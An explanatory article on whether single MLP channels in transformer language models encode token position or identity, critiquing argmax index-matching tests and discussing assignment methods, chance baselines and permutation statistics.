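# Do individual MLP channels in language models track position or token identity? The tests and what they show

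## What an MLP channel is and what specialisation would mean

A language model such as GPT-2 or Llama splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each token, predicts the next one. Nearly all such models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token to another. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, also called feed-forward layers, process each token separately. They hold about two thirds of the parameters in the models studied in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023).

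Halfway through its computation, an MLP layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for each token. Each place in that list is a channel, or neuron. If one channel were large at the third token of every text and near zero elsewhere, or large at the word "an" and near zero elsewhere, a researcher could read that information directly from the channel. The layer might instead encode position and identity across so many channels that no single one means much. Experiments can test which is true, but the answer depends a good deal on what counts as a channel and what counts as specialised.

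### One token's way through the layer

Most of this research uses the description of the transformer in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). For each token, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers for that vocabulary entry. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back.

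For the plain kind of MLP layer, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write the computation as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

where $x$ is the residual stream after a normalising step, the $W$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. One common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Another is GELU, $z\Phi(z)$ with $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution, a smoothed ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. The channels are the entries of $\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}})$. For channel $j$ alone,

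$$a_j = \sigma(w_{\text{in}}^{j}\cdot x + b_{\text{in}}^{j})$$

and the channel adds $a_j\,w_{\text{out}}^{j}$ to the stream. The vector $w_{\text{in}}^{j}$ is the channel's reader: it decides for which inputs the channel is active. The vector $w_{\text{out}}^{j}$ is its writer, and it decides what the channel contributes when it is.

As a toy example, suppose the stream has only three numbers, which are (2, −1, 0.5) at the token "an". A channel has the reader (1, 0, 2) and a bias of −1. The dot product is 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, the bias lowers it to 2, and ReLU leaves it unchanged (GELU would give 1.95). The channel multiplies its writer, (0, 0.5, −1), by 2 and adds the result, (0, 1, −2), to the stream. At another token, the stream is (−1, 3, 0). The dot product plus the bias is then −2, so ReLU gives zero and the channel adds nothing.

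Most current models use a gated layer instead. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, introduced the form called SwiGLU, which *Prox* (2026) describes as the most widely adopted gated variant, with Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral as examples:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x\big)$$

Swish, another smoothed ReLU, is $z$ times the sigmoid of $z$, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each channel now has two sets of input weights, one for the gate and one for the linear input, and its activation is the product of the two results. The third matrix adds parameters, so Shazeer kept the comparison fair by cutting the number of channels by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, over a stream of 768 dimensions. The gated layers still predicted missing text slightly better, though Shazeer offered no explanation. A gated layer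 therefore has fewer channels than a plain one with the same parameter budget.

Gating also changes what a large activation means, because the activation can now be large and negative. Give the toy channel a gate reader of (1, 0, 0) and a linear reader of (0, 1, −1). At "an" the gate yields Swish(2) = 1.76, the linear input yields −1.5, and the activation is −2.64, so the channel is strongly active and subtracts its writer. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) gives the more realistic example of a channel whose gate detects "a verb should come next" and whose linear reader detects the word "review" as a candidate. The activation stays small unless the model expects a verb. If it does, the sign of the activation depends on whether the evidence is for or against "review".

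They also point out that flipping the signs of a gated channel's linear reader and its writer together reverses the sign of the channel's activation without changing the model's output. The sign is therefore arbitrary, so a test that looks for the channel with the largest value in a gated layer can give different answers for functionally identical models unless it takes absolute values.

Results also depend on where in the layer we measure. A channel's activation is its value after the nonlinearity (and after the gate's multiplication) but before the down-projection, the matrix that turns thousands of channels back into a vector the width of the stream. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The sets built from channel activations were about a hundredth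 the size of those built from the coordinates of the layer's output.

### Why the channel axes are special

They attribute the gap to channels forming a privileged basis, a set of coordinate axes that the architecture treats differently from other directions.

Layers read from and write to the residual stream only through matrices, so one can rotate the whole stream without changing the model's predictions by building the rotation into every matrix that writes to it and the reverse rotation into every matrix that reads from it. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, did this to a model of 200 million parameters, after replacing its normalisation step with one that doesn't depend on the choice of axes. The loss changed by less than it does between two training runs with different random seeds. So the architecture gives no reason to expect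 a single stream coordinate to be more meaningful than any other direction in the stream. The same is true of the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, since that output is a vector added to the stream.

Channels lack this freedom. Suppose two of them receive (1, −1) before a ReLU, which turns the pair into (1, 0). Rotate the pair by 45 degrees beforehand and it becomes (1.41, 0). ReLU leaves that alone, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The answer has changed, so the rotated layer is a different layer. The entry-by-entry product in a gated layer has the same effect. (Shuffling the channels into a new order, along with their weights, does remain harmless, so a channel's index number carries no information.)

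This makes single-channel meaning possible and somewhat favours it during training, because a nonlinearity can switch a property on or off cleanly when the property has its own channel, but it does not guarantee it. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a privileged basis a minimal condition for the question about individual neurons to make sense, and add that properties of the input often fail to line up with the axes anyway. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that ordinary MLPs trained on clustered data, without cluster labels, develop channels aligned with a single cluster, and that many of these channels are active mainly on that cluster. The result does not show how common such channels are in a language model.

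The contrast with the residual stream is less clean in practice than in theory. In the 200-million-parameter model, Elhage and colleagues found that 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates had extreme values in a typical layer, which should not happen if the axes were arbitrary. They ruled out the normalising step and rounding error as causes, and tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, the standard training algorithm, because it rescales the update of each weight separately. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched stream coordinates across 12 models. The average correlation between matched coordinates was 0.27 on the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap is tiny, but it favoured the models' own axes in every pair of models, and most of it appeared during training. An optimised rotation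 produced a much better match than the models' own axes.

Some papers in this literature use "neuron" or "channel" to mean a coordinate of the residual stream. Below, "channel" always means an intermediate coordinate of an MLP layer.

### Three ways to store four labels

A label here means any known property of a token. Suppose four labels can apply to the same token at once, and four channels are available to record them. The table shows the activations of channels 1 to 4 when each label applies alone, under three invented recording schemes.

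| Label | Local code | Sparse code | Dense code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token is "an" | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 3, 1, 3, 1 |
| The token is third in the text | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 3, 1, 1, 3 |
| The previous token is a comma | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 3, 3, 1 |
| The text is medical | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 3, 1, 3 |

In the local code, each label has its own channel. In the sparse code, each label has a small group of channels. An active channel 2 could mean "an" or third place, and channel 1 or channel 3 is needed to tell which. In the dense code, every channel is active for every label, and the pattern across them carries the information. A distributed code is any code in which a label can be read only from several channels together, so the sparse and dense codes are both distributed. Gurnee and colleagues compare these codes to those in neuroscience, which range from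 a single brain cell that responds to pictures of Jennifer Aniston to a code over a whole brain region.

A channel that responds to one property is monosemantic; a channel that responds to several unrelated ones, like channel 2 in the sparse code, is polysemantic. Four channels form six different pairs, so the sparse code could represent two more properties. It would then represent more properties than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Sharing channels causes interference. If the token is "an" and a comma precedes it, all four channels of the sparse code are active, just as they are at the third token of a medical text.

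*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes two ideas that people often treat as one. Each can occur without the other. Two labels stored in two channels as (2, 1) and (1, 2) make both channels polysemantic, even though there are enough channels for each label to have its own. A word embedding can hold more properties than it has dimensions, which is superposition, but it has no privileged axes for those properties to be misaligned with.

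Small groups of channels with a shared function do occur in real models. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six channels in Llama-3.1-8B, one in each of six layers, that raise the probability of words starting with a vowel after "an". Those layers contain 86,016 channels, 14,336 in each. The researchers switched off all of them except the six and four of the handful of channels that rank among the most influential on more than a fifth of all prompts, and the model's predictions after "an" barely changed. Switching off only the six changed most predictions a great deal, but removing any one of them did almost nothing. Shilov and colleagues compare the group to redundant voting. A small group is therefore not necessarily a sparse code in the sense of the table, because its channels might each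 identify "an" on their own and duplicate one another.

### Always, and only then

To call a channel specialised for a label is to make two claims: that it is active whenever the label holds, and that it is rarely active otherwise. Recall measures how far the first is true and precision how far the second is. With TP for the tokens where label and activity coincide, FP for activity without the label and FN for the label without activity,

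$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

and the F1 score, which Gurnee and colleagues use to pick out promising channels, is twice the product of the two divided by their sum.

A channel can have high recall for a label without being specialised for it. Suppose "an" makes up 100 of 10,000 tokens, and a channel is active at 90 of them and at 1% of the other tokens (99 of 9,900). Its recall is 0.90, but more than half of its activations are at other tokens, so its precision is only 0.48 and its F1 is 0.62. Precision is even lower for rarer labels. Any given position occurs once per text, so in texts of 1,000 tokens, a channel that is always active at position three and at 1% of other positions has a precision of about 9%. For comparison, a channel that is active at random on 5% of tokens has a recall of 5% for any label, and a precision equal to that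 label's share of the text.

A channel with high recall and low precision may be polysemantic, or it may track something broader than the label. One with high precision and low recall may track something narrower, such as French nouns when the label was French text. Precision also depends on the comparison data. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of searching for a "politician" channel. If the dataset contains only names of people, a channel for political content in general will pass. If it contains politicians' names and random tokens, a channel for any person will pass. Both scores also depend on the threshold above which a channel counts as active, which researchers have to choose because GELU and Swish rarely return an exact zero.

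### Which label?

People test for quite different kinds of labels, and Gurnee and colleagues found at least one channel in GPT-2 models for most of them.

- **Absolute position** is the token's index in the text, whatever the token is. Some channels vary in activation with that index alone.
- **Current token** is the vocabulary entry at that place. Certain channels respond to a single letter of the alphabet and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it.
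- **Short token sequence** covers labels that involve the last few tokens. One channel is active almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma.
- **Next token** concerns the prediction. One channel lowers the probability of every whole number between 1700 and 2050, in effect of years.
- **Wider context** is a property of the passage, such as being medical.

An MLP layer works on one token at a time, so a channel can respond to a comma one place back, or to a medical passage, only if an earlier attention layer has carried that information into the current token's stream. A channel can respond to the current token itself without attention, because the stream starts as that token's embedding. But no single layer the size of one in Llama-3.1-8B could give each token in a 50,000-token vocabulary its own channel, because the vocabulary has more than three times as many entries as the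 layer has channels.

The labels also overlap, which complicates every test that relies on activations alone. If every text in a sample opens with the same word and that word never occurs later, a channel for that word and a channel for position one behave identically on that sample. The labels overlap in a different way for the "an" channels in Llama, which can be classed as current-token channels by when they matter or as next-token channels by their effect on the prediction.

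## Matching the strongest channel to a position or token index

Position and current token are convenient labels because they already come as numbers: a token's place in the text and its entry number in the vocabulary. Channels have numbers too. One could therefore run a text through the model, find the argmax channel at each token (the channel with the largest activation in the layer), and count how often its number equals the token's number. With $A_t$ for the number of the argmax channel at token $t$, $L_t$ for the label and $n$ for the number of tokens,

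$$\text{match rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[A_t = L_t]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A blind guess among $d$ channels is right with probability $1/d$, which is 0.033% for a layer of 3,072 channels. So it is tempting to read a match rate well above $1/d$ as a sign that channels track the label, and a rate near $1/d$ as a sign that they don't.

Neither conclusion follows. No published study seems to have tested whether the strongest channel's number matches the position or token index in a named model, so the case against this test rests on analysis rather than results. The nearest published work, *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita et al., 2023), measures how strongly each channel's activity depends on position, without using the channel's number.

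### Channel numbers are arbitrary

An MLP layer's output is a sum with one term per channel, plus a constant. Take any reordering $\pi$ of the numbers 1 to $d$, and build a second layer whose channel $j$ has the reader, bias and writer of the first layer's channel $\pi(j)$. Then

$$\sum_{j=1}^{d}\sigma\big(w_{\text{in}}^{\pi(j)}\cdot x+b_{\text{in}}^{\pi(j)}\big)\,w_{\text{out}}^{\pi(j)} \;=\; \sum_{j=1}^{d}\sigma\big(w_{\text{in}}^{j}\cdot x+b_{\text{in}}^{j}\big)\,w_{\text{out}}^{j}$$

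for every input $x$, because both sides add up the same $d$ terms in a different order. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, give this proof for networks with a single hidden layer, which is the form of an MLP layer. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, extend it to gated layers, where the gate reader and the linear reader have to move together.

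Suppose a perfectly specialised layer has $K$ equally common labels and $K$ channels, and each channel wins exactly when its own label holds. If the channels are in random order, the channel for any given label has the matching index with probability $1/K$. The average match rate is therefore $1/K$, the same as random guessing.

Four labels have 24 possible orders. Nine match no label, eight match one, six match two, and one matches all four. (Exactly three is impossible, since the fourth would then match too.) The same perfectly specialised layer can therefore score 0%, 25%, 50% or 100%, depending on the order, which has no effect on any prediction.

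Randomly shuffling the channels of any layer makes the strongest channel at a given token equally likely to get each of the $d$ indices. As long as every label lies between 1 and $d$, the expected match rate is therefore $1/d$, whether the channels track the label perfectly, loosely or not at all.

Nothing in the usual training procedure would put the channels into a meaningful order. Every channel's initial weights come from the same random distribution, and the training algorithm applies the same rule to each channel, so every final order is equally likely. Oh and colleagues rely on the interchangeability of channels at initialisation for a different test, of how readers pair with writers. As a control, they renumber the channels, moving each channel's weights with it, and check that their statistic stays the same, which the literal match rate would not.

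Token and position numbers are nearly as arbitrary. If the comma is entry 11 in one model's vocabulary and entry 1,919 in another's, a perfect comma channel would have to be channel 11 in the first model and channel 1,919 in the second to match. Position numbers shift by one depending on whether counting starts at zero or one. In a vocabulary of 50,000 entries, about 94% have numbers higher than that of any channel in a layer of 3,072, so they can never match.

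Hayashi (2026), in *Lost and Found in Translation*, proves a version of the same point for variational autoencoders, networks in which an encoder compresses an input into a code and a decoder reconstructs the input from it. Hayashi compares the labels that the encoder and decoder give to the same code. In one case the two labels are always equal. In the other, the decoder's labels are reordered so that none keeps its number. All labels are equally common in both cases, and either label fully determines the other, so standard summary statistics are identical even though the rate of agreement is 100% in the first case and zero in the second.

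### Why 1/d can be the wrong baseline

The average over all orders is $1/d$, but a trained layer comes in one particular order. If its winners and the labels are statistically independent, the expected match rate for that layer is

$$\sum_{k} P(A=k)\,P(L=k)$$

the probability that channel $k$ wins times the probability that the label is $k$, added up over all $k$. This equals $1/d$ if all channels win equally often and every label lies between 1 and $d$. It also equals $1/d$ if there are exactly $d$ labels and they are equally common. Real text and real layers need not satisfy either condition.

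Suppose one channel in a layer of 3,072 wins at 40% of tokens, and its number happens to be the vocabulary number of a token that makes up 5% of the text. If there is no link between the channels and the tokens, that channel alone produces matches at $0.40 \times 0.05 = 2\%$ of tokens. The other channels add only about 0.02 percentage points if the remaining wins and labels are spread evenly. A sample of 100,000 tokens would then contain about 2,000 matches, roughly 60 times the 33 predicted by a chance rate of $1/d$.

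The baseline is simpler for positions, because every position is equally common in texts of equal length. With texts of 1,024 tokens, it is the share of wins that go to channels 1 to 1,024, divided by 1,024. If the channel with 40% of the wins is in that range, the baseline is 0.059%, nearly twice $1/d$. If it isn't, the baseline is 0.020%, and a real excess of matches could go unnoticed if the total stays below $1/d$.

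Such lopsided layers are plausible. *Darkness Visible* (2026) lists seven channels in a language model that are each active at 79% to 91% of about 512,000 tokens. A channel active at 90% of tokens has many more chances to have the largest activation than one active at 0.1%, although being active doesn't guarantee that it will.

A match rate clearly above the product formula shows that winners and labels are related in some way. A rate at or below it is inconclusive, because channels that detect the labels perfectly can still score zero if their indices are in the wrong order. High raw agreement is also uninformative without the baseline. Hayashi points out that two sides that always give the same single label agree 100% of the time but share no information. In the argmax test, this would happen if channel 3 won at every token and the sample contained only third tokens. The product formula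 would then also give a baseline of 100%.

### Fitting the pairing before scoring it

Researchers in unsupervised part-of-speech tagging have long dealt with the same problem. Their programs sort words into numbered groups without information about parts of speech, so group 7 may hold verbs in one run and adjectives in the next. *Bridging Pre-trained Language Models and Hand-crafted Features for Unsupervised POS Tagging* (2022) describes the correspondence between group numbers and real tags as unknown and different from model to model. Researchers therefore estimate the correspondence from the data before computing a score. For channels, the procedure would be as follows.

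1. Record the layer's activations on a collection of texts, and set some whole texts aside.
2. Standardise each channel by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the remaining texts. Then find the winner at each token.
3. On the remaining texts, count how often each channel wins for each label, and use the counts to assign channels to labels.
4. On the texts set aside, measure how often the assigned channel wins.
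5. Shuffle the labels and repeat steps 3 and 4. Do this $B$ times to learn which scores occur when there is no link.

Standardising is necessary because the raw size of an activation is nearly as arbitrary as the channel's number. Multiplying one channel's reader and bias by 1,000 and dividing its writer by 1,000 leaves a ReLU layer's output unchanged, but makes that channel's activation larger than almost every other channel's whenever it is active. Standardising cancels the factor of 1,000. Theiss and colleagues call this invariance to rescaling the positive-scaling symmetry. It does not hold exactly for GELU, but in a gated layer one can rescale the linear reader and the writer in the same way, whatever the gate's nonlinearity.

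Standardising also changes the winner to the channel whose activation is most unusual for that channel. For example, if channels are either off or on at a fixed strength, one that is on at half of all tokens has a standardised activation of 1 when it is on, while one that is on at a single token in 10,000 has a standardised activation of about 100. This suits a search for channels specialised in rare labels, but it also allows a stray activation in a channel that is almost always off to win.

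**Assigning channels to labels** can follow two rules, which may give quite different scores. Suppose the fitting texts contain 100 tokens for each of three labels, with these winners:

| | Channel 1 wins | Channel 2 wins | Channel 3 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label 1 | 5 | 90 | 5 |
| Label 2 | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Label 3 | 80 | 10 | 10 |

The literal test counts only the diagonal, which holds 75 of the 300 tokens. That is 25%, below the 33% expected from guessing, even though labels 1 and 3 each have one channel that wins clearly more often than the others. A majority vote instead assigns each label the channel that wins most often for it, which is channel 2 for labels 1 and 2 and channel 1 for label 3. This matches 230 tokens, or 77%.

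The majority vote can mislead because it lets labels share a channel. If one channel won at every token, the vote would assign it to every label and score 100%, even though knowing the winner would not help identify the label. Evaluations of part-of-speech taggers usually vote in the other direction, giving each group its most frequent tag. *Review of Unsupervised POS Tagging and Its Implications on Language Acquisition* (2023) explains that the resulting score, called many-to-one accuracy, also has a flaw, since it tends to rise with the number of groups and reaches 100% when every word has a group to itself.

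In a one-to-one assignment, no two labels can share a channel. The best one for the table pairs label 1 with channel 2, label 2 with channel 3 and label 3 with channel 1, for a total of 200 tokens, or 67%. Three labels allow only six pairings, but thousands of channels allow too many to try them all. A simple shortcut is to take the largest count first, then the largest still available, and so on, but this can give a much lower total than the best assignment. If label 1 has counts of 10 and 9 for two channels and label 2 has counts of 9 and 0, the shortcut takes the 10 and then has to take the 0, for a total of 10, while the other pairing gives 18.

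The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn developed in 1955, always finds a pairing with the best total. It starts from a table of the counts with a minus sign, so the best pairing has the lowest total. It then adds or subtracts constants along whole rows and columns. Each step changes the total of every complete pairing by the same amount, so the best pairing stays the best. Once the table has no negative entries and contains a complete pairing made only of zeros, that pairing is the answer. The two sides can differ in size. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) describes how to pad the smaller side with dummy entries that have very high values, and notes that some software libraries accept unequal sides directly.

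The same algorithm is commonly used to compare the hidden units of two networks. *REPAIR* (2022) describes a method that pairs units to maximise the sum of the correlations between their activations. *Deep Networks on Toroids* (2022) matches units by their weights instead, and solves the same pairing problem with a different algorithm. When the second network is the first with its units shuffled, the weights are almost surely enough for that procedure to recover the original pairing.

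A one-to-one assignment can underestimate specialisation, though. Any label left without a channel counts as a failure, so it makes sense to test no more labels than there are channels. Duplicate channels are harder to avoid. If two channels both detect "an" and each is strongest about half the time, the assignment counts only one of them. The *Review* reports the same tendency in tagging, where one-to-one accuracy falls as the number of groups grows.

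**Held-out text** matters because a fitted assignment can score perfectly on the data used to fit it. Suppose 500 different tokens each occur once in the fitting texts. Each token is assigned the channel that won at its only occurrence, so the assignment is right all 500 times, even if the winners were random. On new text, random and equally frequent winners would match the assignment about 0.03% of the time. This inflation shrinks slowly as examples are added. With $m$ examples per label, the score on the fitting data can't drop below $1/m$, because the assigned channel must have won at least one of them. The problem is serious for token identity, because most vocabulary entries are rare. It is less serious for position, because a thousand texts give a thousand examples of every position up to the length of the shortest text.

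**Shuffling** shows what score to expect from the fitted procedure when the labels are irrelevant. Call a shuffle a hit if its held-out score is at least as high as the real one. Then

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{hits}}{B + 1}$$

is the p-value, the probability of a score this high in the absence of a link. The real labelling counts as one of the possible orders, which is why 1 appears in both places. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation p-values should never be zero*, warn against the simpler formula, hits divided by $B$. It understates the p-value by about $1/B$ and can return exactly zero, which a complete list of all orders never could. The error is most harmful when researchers test many layers or labels at once. A standard correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, and zero stays zero. With $B = 999$, the number Oh and colleagues use in their main tests, the smallest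 possible p-value is 0.001. If someone tests 100 labels separately, that becomes 0.1 after correction, so they need more shuffles.

*Exact testing with random permutations* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2018) sets out the conditions under which the formula is exact. If there is no link between channel and label, the shuffled labellings have to be as plausible as the real one, which is difficult to achieve with text. Neighbouring tokens share a topic, and a channel for that topic may be the strongest many times in a row. Shuffling the labels individually breaks up those runs, which can make chance scores look less variable than they are. For token identity, one can instead pair the activations from one text with the tokens of another. This would leave the position labels unchanged, since the third token is third in every text, so for position one can rotate the position numbers within each text by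 a random amount.

A low p-value establishes a link, but the link may be tiny. With a million tokens, a held-out score of 0.2% could be far outside the range of shuffled scores around 0.1%, even though the assigned channel is not the strongest at 998 of every 1,000 tokens.

### What a single winner leaves out

Even when every step is done properly, the test keeps only the strongest channel at each token and discards the rest. This is a problem even for a local code. If the third token of a text is "an", the channel for position three and the channel for "an" should both be active, but the test keeps only the stronger one. It would therefore miss a perfect position detector at any token where a detector for something else is more active. Standardising doesn't prevent this, because both channels are responding to the features they detect.

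A channel can also carry information without having a large positive activation. One of the seven channels in *Darkness Visible* is active at 88% of tokens and marks the boundaries between clauses by being inactive, so it doesn't have the largest activation there. In gated layers, activations can be strongly negative, as with Gerstner and Schütze's "review" channel. An ordinary argmax ignores these negative activations. Taking absolute values includes them, but then the same channel wins whether its activation is evidence for or against the word. It is better to treat "channel 7, positive" and "channel 7, negative" as separate outcomes and let the fitted assignment map each one to an index, so that the arbitrary sign of a gated channel doesn't affect the result.

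Distributed codes are beyond repair. Three channels that can each be off (0) or on (1) have eight joint patterns, from 000 to 111, and can therefore record eight labels. A linear readout, which adds up the activations with fixed weights, recovers all of them. For the label with pattern $c$, compute

$$s_c(a) = \sum_{j=1}^{3}(2c_j-1)(2a_j-1)$$

where $a$ holds the three activations. Each channel that agrees with the pattern adds 1, and each that disagrees subtracts 1. The score is 3 for the correct label and at most 1 for any other. For the pattern 101, the formula reduces to $2a_1 - 2a_2 + 2a_3 - 1$, which is 3 at (1, 0, 1) and 1 at (1, 1, 1).

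The argmax of three channels has only three outcomes, so a one-to-one assignment can credit at most three of the eight labels, or 37.5% of tokens if the labels are equally common. A majority vote can score too high instead. If ties go to the channel with the lowest number, each label always has the same winner and the vote scores 100%, even though channel 1 wins for five of the eight labels. Shuffled labels would score about 62.5%, so the p-value would be low. The link would be real, but the winner usually wouldn't identify the label. As channels are added, the number of on/off patterns grows much faster than the number of argmax outcomes. Ten channels give ten argmax outcomes but 1,024 patterns, enough to record every position in a text of 1,024 tokens.

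*Codebook Features* (2023) describes a small trained network with a similar shortage of channels. Its MLP layers have 128 channels each, and its training data came from an artificial system with 100 numbered states. The researchers built in a codebook, a learned list of vectors from which the network has to choose one to represent a layer's activity. In the last three MLP layers, some codebook entries reliably responded to a single state (100 possibilities) and others to a particular digit after a particular state (686 possibilities). With so few channels, the layer has to spread this information over combinations of them. The tokens that activated individual channels most strongly seemed to follow no consistent pattern, although the researchers call that observation anecdotal. The result may not carry over to ordinary language models, because the codebook was part of the network during training.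 It does show that a layer can hold precise information about its input even when little of it can be read from its strongest channel.

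## Correlations, single-channel probes and their chance baselines

An argmax test counts a channel only at tokens where it is the strongest in its layer. Scoring each channel against the label separately gives full credit even to a position detector that always comes second, and the channels' index numbers don't affect the scores. But GPT-2 medium has 98,304 channels, and the highest of that many scores can look impressive even if no channel is related to the label.

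### Four scores for one channel and one label

Write $a$ for a channel's activation, $y$ for a label that is 1 where it holds and 0 elsewhere, and $p$ for the share of tokens where it holds. The simplest score is the difference of means,

$$\Delta = E[a \mid y=1] - E[a \mid y=0]$$

which is in the channel's own units. Those units are nearly arbitrary, so the score allows a fair comparison between channels only after standardising.

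The Pearson correlation divides the covariance of $a$ and $y$ by both standard deviations. For a yes/no label it reduces to

$$r = \frac{\Delta\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sigma_a}$$

with $\sigma_a$ the channel's standard deviation. For a given standardised difference of means, the correlation therefore shrinks as the label gets rarer. Its square is the share of the channel's variance that the label accounts for. In *Universal Neurons*, Gurnee and colleagues score channels against labels by how much the variance falls when they split the tokens by label, which for a yes/no label is exactly $r^2$.

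Mutual information measures how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label, in bits:

$$I(a;y) = \sum_{a,y} P(a,y)\,\log_2\frac{P(a,y)}{P(a)\,P(y)}$$

where the activations first have to go into a limited number of bins. It picks up relationships that a correlation misses. A channel that is active at the start and end of every text but not in the middle has a correlation near zero with the position number, yet its mutual information with position is clearly above zero.

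The last score comes from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a label from a model's activations. A $k$-sparse probe is a linear classifier that uses at most $k$ channels. With $k = 1$, it predicts the label when $wa + b$ is positive, which is a threshold on one channel's activation $a$. The usual score is the F1 of its predictions on new text. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues first keep the channels with the largest difference of means. For small $k$, they then run a search that provably finds the best set among those channels, and fit a logistic regression on the chosen set.

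These scores can differ widely for the same channel. Suppose a word makes up 1 in 1,000 tokens, and a channel is on (1) at 95% of the word's occurrences and 1% of other tokens, and off (0) otherwise. In a million tokens, the channel is on at 950 of the word's 1,000 occurrences and at 9,990 other tokens.

| Score | Value | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.94 | 1 |
| Recall | 0.95 | 1 |
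| Precision | 0.087 | 1 |
| F1 | 0.16 | 1 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.29 | 1 |
| Mutual information | 0.0060 bits | 0.0114 bits |

More than nine in ten of the channel's activations are at other words, even though the difference of means makes it look like a nearly perfect detector. Mutual information gives an intermediate result. Knowing whether the channel is active removes about half of the uncertainty about the word, mostly because the word is very unlikely when the channel is inactive.

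The composition of the data matters as much as the choice of score. On a dataset with equal numbers of occurrences and other tokens, this channel's precision rises from 9% to 99% and its F1 from 0.16 to 0.97. A channel can therefore have a high F1 on balanced data even if it is nearly always responding to something else on ordinary text.

### The best of 98,304

Now suppose that none of GPT-2 medium's channels has any link to a label, and that someone computes all the correlations on 1,000 independent tokens. Each correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{1000} = 0.032$. By definition, 5% of them have a p-value below 0.05, which is about 4,900 channels. For the largest, find the $z$ at which one would expect a single channel to be that far out:

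$$98{,}304 \times P(|Z| > z) = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad z \approx 4.4$$

where $Z$ follows the normal distribution. The best channel then has an absolute correlation of about $4.4 \times 0.032 = 0.14$. On its own, a correlation of 0.14 in 1,000 tokens has a p-value of about 0.00001. To pass at the 5% level after multiplying the p-value by the number of channels, a correlation has to reach about 0.16.

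Rare labels are worse, because the normal approximation breaks down. Take a word that occurs once in the 1,000 tokens, and suppose every channel is active at just one token, chosen at random. About 98 of the 98,304 channels will be active on that word by chance, and each will have a correlation of 1 with it. Fixing this requires data with more occurrences of the word, because no correction of a normal p-value helps.

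Mutual information has a related problem, because chance can only raise the estimate. If a channel is on at random half the time, its true mutual information with position is zero, but an estimate from 100 texts of 1,024 tokens will be around 0.007 bits, which is larger than the value for the genuine link in the table.

All of this assumes independent tokens, but in real text both labels and activations come in runs. A run of 50 medical tokens that coincides with a run of activity in some channel is closer to one coincidence than to 50. In a simple model where a channel's activation correlates at $\varphi_a$ from one token to the next, and the label at $\varphi_y$, the sample is worth roughly

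$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\varphi_a\varphi_y}{1+\varphi_a\varphi_y}$$

independent tokens. If both are 0.9, then 1,000 tokens are worth about 105. The best of the 98,304 unrelated channels now has a correlation of about 0.4, and more than half of all channels pass $p < 0.05$ if one calculates the p-value as though the tokens were independent.

The formula multiplies the two values, so the effect is small if either is near zero. Topic labels are therefore affected most. The label "this token is *an*" rarely holds twice in a row, so runs of activity matter less for it. But a surname may occur 40 times in one text and nowhere else, and then any channel that tracks that text's subject will correlate with the surname.

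### What each baseline removes

Choosing the best channel on one set of texts and measuring it on another removes the selection bias. The 0.14 from the example then falls to about zero, give or take 0.03. The second set has to consist of whole texts, or the surname from the previous paragraph will turn up in both. The threshold of a single-channel probe also has to be chosen on the first set and tested on the second, because choosing it is part of the fit.

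To see how high the best score can get by luck, one can shuffle the labels, recompute all 98,304 correlations, record the highest, and repeat. Because the search covers all channels, the best real score should be compared with the best shuffled one. Instead of shuffling, one can keep the runs intact by sliding the whole sequence of labels along the text by a random distance, with the end wrapping round to the start.

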